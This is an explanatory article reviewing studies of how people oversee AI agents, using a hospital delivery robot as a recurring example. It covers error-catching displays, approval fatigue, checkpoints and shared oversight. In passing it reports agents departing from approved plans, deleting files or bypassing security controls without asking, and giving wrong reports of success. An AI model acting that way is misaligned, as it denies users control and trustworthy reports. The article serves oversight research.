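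The second study compared three summaries of a finished task. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to evidence. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Right judgements of wrong answers | Right judgements of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% |
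| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. The researchers chose the specification for the third study and linked each item to the matching part of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g |
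|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in units of how much individual results vary. For the time needed to catch an error, the standard deviation was about 62 seconds:

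```
g ≈ (230 − 271) / 62 × correction for small samples
  ≈ −0.66 × 0.97
  ≈ −0.65 (with unrounded figures)
```

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If times follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means that about 74% of successful searches with the new display were faster than the average successful search with the ordinary display.

With so few people, these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving. The interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect could be almost zero or very large.

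The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. Accuracy rose by two judgements out of 48 with the new display, only because people rejected two fewer correct answers.

### Preventing a problem and stopping one

A plan can also prevent mistakes that people would otherwise have to catch. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. The abstract does not specify whether the participants were laypeople.

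Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at stopping such an action to the same degree once it was visible. A nurse who agreed a route with the robot in advance might keep it away from the fire door on more trips, but would not necessarily be much better at intervening if it stopped there anyway. Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended partly on whether people could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

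An agent may also depart from a plan after the user has approved it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 accounts of agents handling a task in ways the user did not want. In 11.5% of these, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. People post about what annoys them, so this figure is not an estimate of how often agents depart from plans. Because departures do happen, a nurse who approves a safe route still needs some way to learn which route the robot took.

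Supervision can work, though. *Dark patterns* are designs that push people into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box for an extra purchase. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for them in 14 of 16 tasks. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. A nurse could do the same without understanding the planner, though some medicine would be late. But watching was hard work. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live view, and they often missed actions when the screen changed quickly.

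### Attention during repeated work

*Looks Fine to Me* studied how people's attention changes over several tasks with the same agent. All 36 participants could program in Python, so they were not laypeople, although six were beginners. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's programs were correct, two visibly failed the supplied checks, and two passed the checks despite a hidden defect.

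In one task, the agent had to add up a club member's charges and subtract refunds, but its program ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, though a participant could find the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Most of them did check the programs, but many of the checks were too general to help:

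| Stage reached | Tasks with a hidden defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did more than run the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two in different ways. The largest drop-off was between doing some kind of check and testing something that could go wrong in that particular task. Five times, people misread the evidence in front of them. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

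Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing. None of these measures reliably distinguished the defects people fixed from those they missed. Time spent on a task was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks involved six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds up, a nurse who became more careful after a failed delivery could lose that caution after a single successful one.

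The effect of feedback may last longer. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the increase.

### Why errors get through

When people in the second Magentic-UI study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But people can't tell from a sensible plan whether the agent carried out each step properly.

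Details that would reveal a mistake tend to get lost in long traces. Participants found Magentic-UI's text repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. A summary is easier to read but can hide the faulty step. The trace may also have no entry for something the agent failed to do. For example, when participants asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, the agent usually went wrong because it did not scroll down to the relevant recipes.

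The most serious failures may be the hardest to notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of agents, most of them software engineers or researchers, to rate written examples of 23 kinds of failure. They expected the kinds they considered more serious to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, so they do not measure what people would catch. But the pattern makes sense for actions such as bypassing a security control, which an agent can do out of the user's sight.

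People also change their minds about what counts as correct. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation. This flexibility is harmless with recipes, but a nurse waiting for urgent medicine might also decide that two minutes in front of a fire door is good enough. That is a reason for the hospital to set the rule about fire doors before the trip.

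In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask users to approve individual actions while the agent works. A single programming job can produce dozens of these requests. Wang and colleagues argue that users get tired and start clicking "OK" without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. They compare it to browser security warnings, which people clicked through more than 90% of the time in earlier research. The comparison is plausible, but they did not measure fatigue in people using agents.

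If the hospital's robot asked for approval 40 times per shift, and one request in 2,000 was dangerous, staff would go 50 shifts on average between dangerous requests. Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce interruptions. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on it widens the agent's permissions, and nothing narrows those permissions again.

An agent that asks too few questions can be as bad as one that asks too many. In the Reddit posts, 276 accounts described an agent that took a consequential step without asking, and 81 described one that asked when it should have carried on. People have more reason to post about an agent that deletes files than about one that asks too often, so these counts may not reflect how common each problem is.

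### Listing requirements and assumptions

The specification display did best in the second Magentic-UI study but did not help people catch more errors in the third. One likely reason is that it marked each completed requirement with a green tick, which can easily make people more confident without giving them new evidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete also got a tick.

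The list of assumptions seems more promising. In the first study, only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington State, where residents could get different prices. Listing this assumption shows users a choice they didn't know the agent had made. Participants in the later studies valued these lists, and some used them to find errors. Three disagreed with the listed assumptions and would have changed them.

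An agent that had never considered fire doors would not list them among its assumptions, so the hospital would have to write "Fire doors stay clear" as a requirement for every trip. The display in the third study showed a yellow question mark beside requirements that nobody could confirm. A question mark beside the fire door rule would give the nurse a reason to look at the photograph of the stop. A tick would be useful only if it came from a camera or a position sensor, because agents' reports of success are often wrong.

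### Confirmation at intermediate points

A user who checks only the final result may find that an early mistake has ruined the later steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of making at least one mistake in 20 steps. Checking every step avoids redoing that work but can take longer than doing the task by hand.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) describe a program that chooses when users should check an agent's work. They watched eight people use agents. Commonly, people looked at the result, searched the steps from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The program estimates how long each of these stages takes and how likely the agent is to get each step right. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints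 with the lowest expected total time.

In one five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and each of the others right 85% to 90% of the time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the program schedules checks after the second, third and fifth. It skips a check after the fourth because the agent is fairly reliable by then and there is little work to redo if it makes a mistake.

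In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time with them. The test used a simulated agent with fixed errors, which makes the comparison fair but does not show how well the program would estimate a real agent's reliability.

The calculation is designed to save time, which is a different aim from catching dangers. It assumes that users will recognise a wrong result when they see it, so once a user confirms a step, the program treats all earlier steps as correct and does not return to them. But in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight participants, the person failed to identify an existing error. In three of these, the person noticed that something had gone wrong but missed the first mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself. If a nurse confirmed "Waiting at the lift" without thinking of the fire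 door, the program would count the stop as checked.

Checkpoints can also let users return to an earlier state. *Task-State Governance* (2026) tested a display that shows users these checkpoints and marks which steps they can undo. The 37 participants rated their sense of control over recovery at 5.56 on average with the display and 4.63 without it. Their median time to intervene was 85 seconds with the display and 66 seconds without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sense of control is useful if the agent edits documents, since the user can restore an old version, but it would not help people trapped behind a blocked fire door.

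### Asking only about consequential steps

Asking for approval less often can also reduce approval fatigue. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the possible harm. The agent would take low-risk steps, such as opening a web page, without asking, and log them so that someone could check them later. It would need confirmation before high-impact steps, such as moving money, deleting data, changing permissions or sending messages. Where possible, it would also choose an option that people can undo, such as saving an email as a draft.

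This design argument isn't based on a user study, but it fits the evidence on attention. A nurse who gets one request per shift is more likely to read it than a nurse who gets 40. The request would also show the nurse when judgement is needed, which people in the study by Chen and colleagues often had trouble recognising.

It is hard to decide in advance which steps are consequential. Waiting for a lift sounds routine, so under a rule based on the type of action, the agent would log the stop in front of the fire door without asking anyone. The hospital could instead base the rule on location and treat any stop near an exit as high-impact, but if it had thought of exits, it could simply forbid these stops. Asking for confirmation makes more sense when the right answer varies, such as whether the robot may leave medicine at an unattended desk.

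For consequential or unclear tasks, Mittal and colleagues propose a "dry run", which would preview the whole job before the agent starts. They also suggest showing screenshots or short video replays afterwards, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's report. Their study did not test either idea. For the robot, a dry run could include the photographs of its stops, even stops that no rule had marked as risky.

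### Sharing the work of oversight

A nurse who rejects an unsafe plan protects only that trip, because the robot will propose the same plan to the next nurse, who may accept it. To protect later trips, someone who can change the robot's rules has to hear about the first nurse's objection.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report by the research institute Data & Society, recommends overseeing an agent's work at several levels, from individual use to the systems of an institution. In the hospital, a fire officer could decide where the robot must never stop, and an engineer could enforce this in software. Nurses could still halt the robot and report what they see. A supervisor could then compare reports from all the wards, since a stop that looks like a one-off to each nurse may happen on every trip.

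Some products already allow part of this. Microsoft is introducing a feature that lets its computer-using agent refer a question to a person named in the settings when it needs confirmation or more information. A hospital could name someone who knows the fire rules and is not waiting for the medicine. But that person would have to be available, and could also suffer from approval fatigue if they received every ward's requests.

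Adding reviewers of the same kind is less useful than it seems. If each person had a 13% chance of catching a flawed plan, as in the study by He and colleagues, and their mistakes were independent, five reviewers would have about a 50% chance between them. But a plausible plan tends to mislead people for the same reason, so the real figure would probably be lower. Reviewers may also check less carefully if they assume someone else already has. A fire officer and a nurse, each with a specific thing to check, are likely to catch more problems than five nurses who all read the same plan.

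The hospital would also have to ask about specific kinds of failure. When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants to recall an agent failing them, only 36 described a specific failure that fit the study, and the answers covered 14 of its 23 categories. After reading concrete examples, participants reported experience with all 23. A ward manager is more likely to learn about the fire door by asking "Have you seen the robot stop in front of a door, a bed or an exit?" than by asking "Any problems with the robot?"
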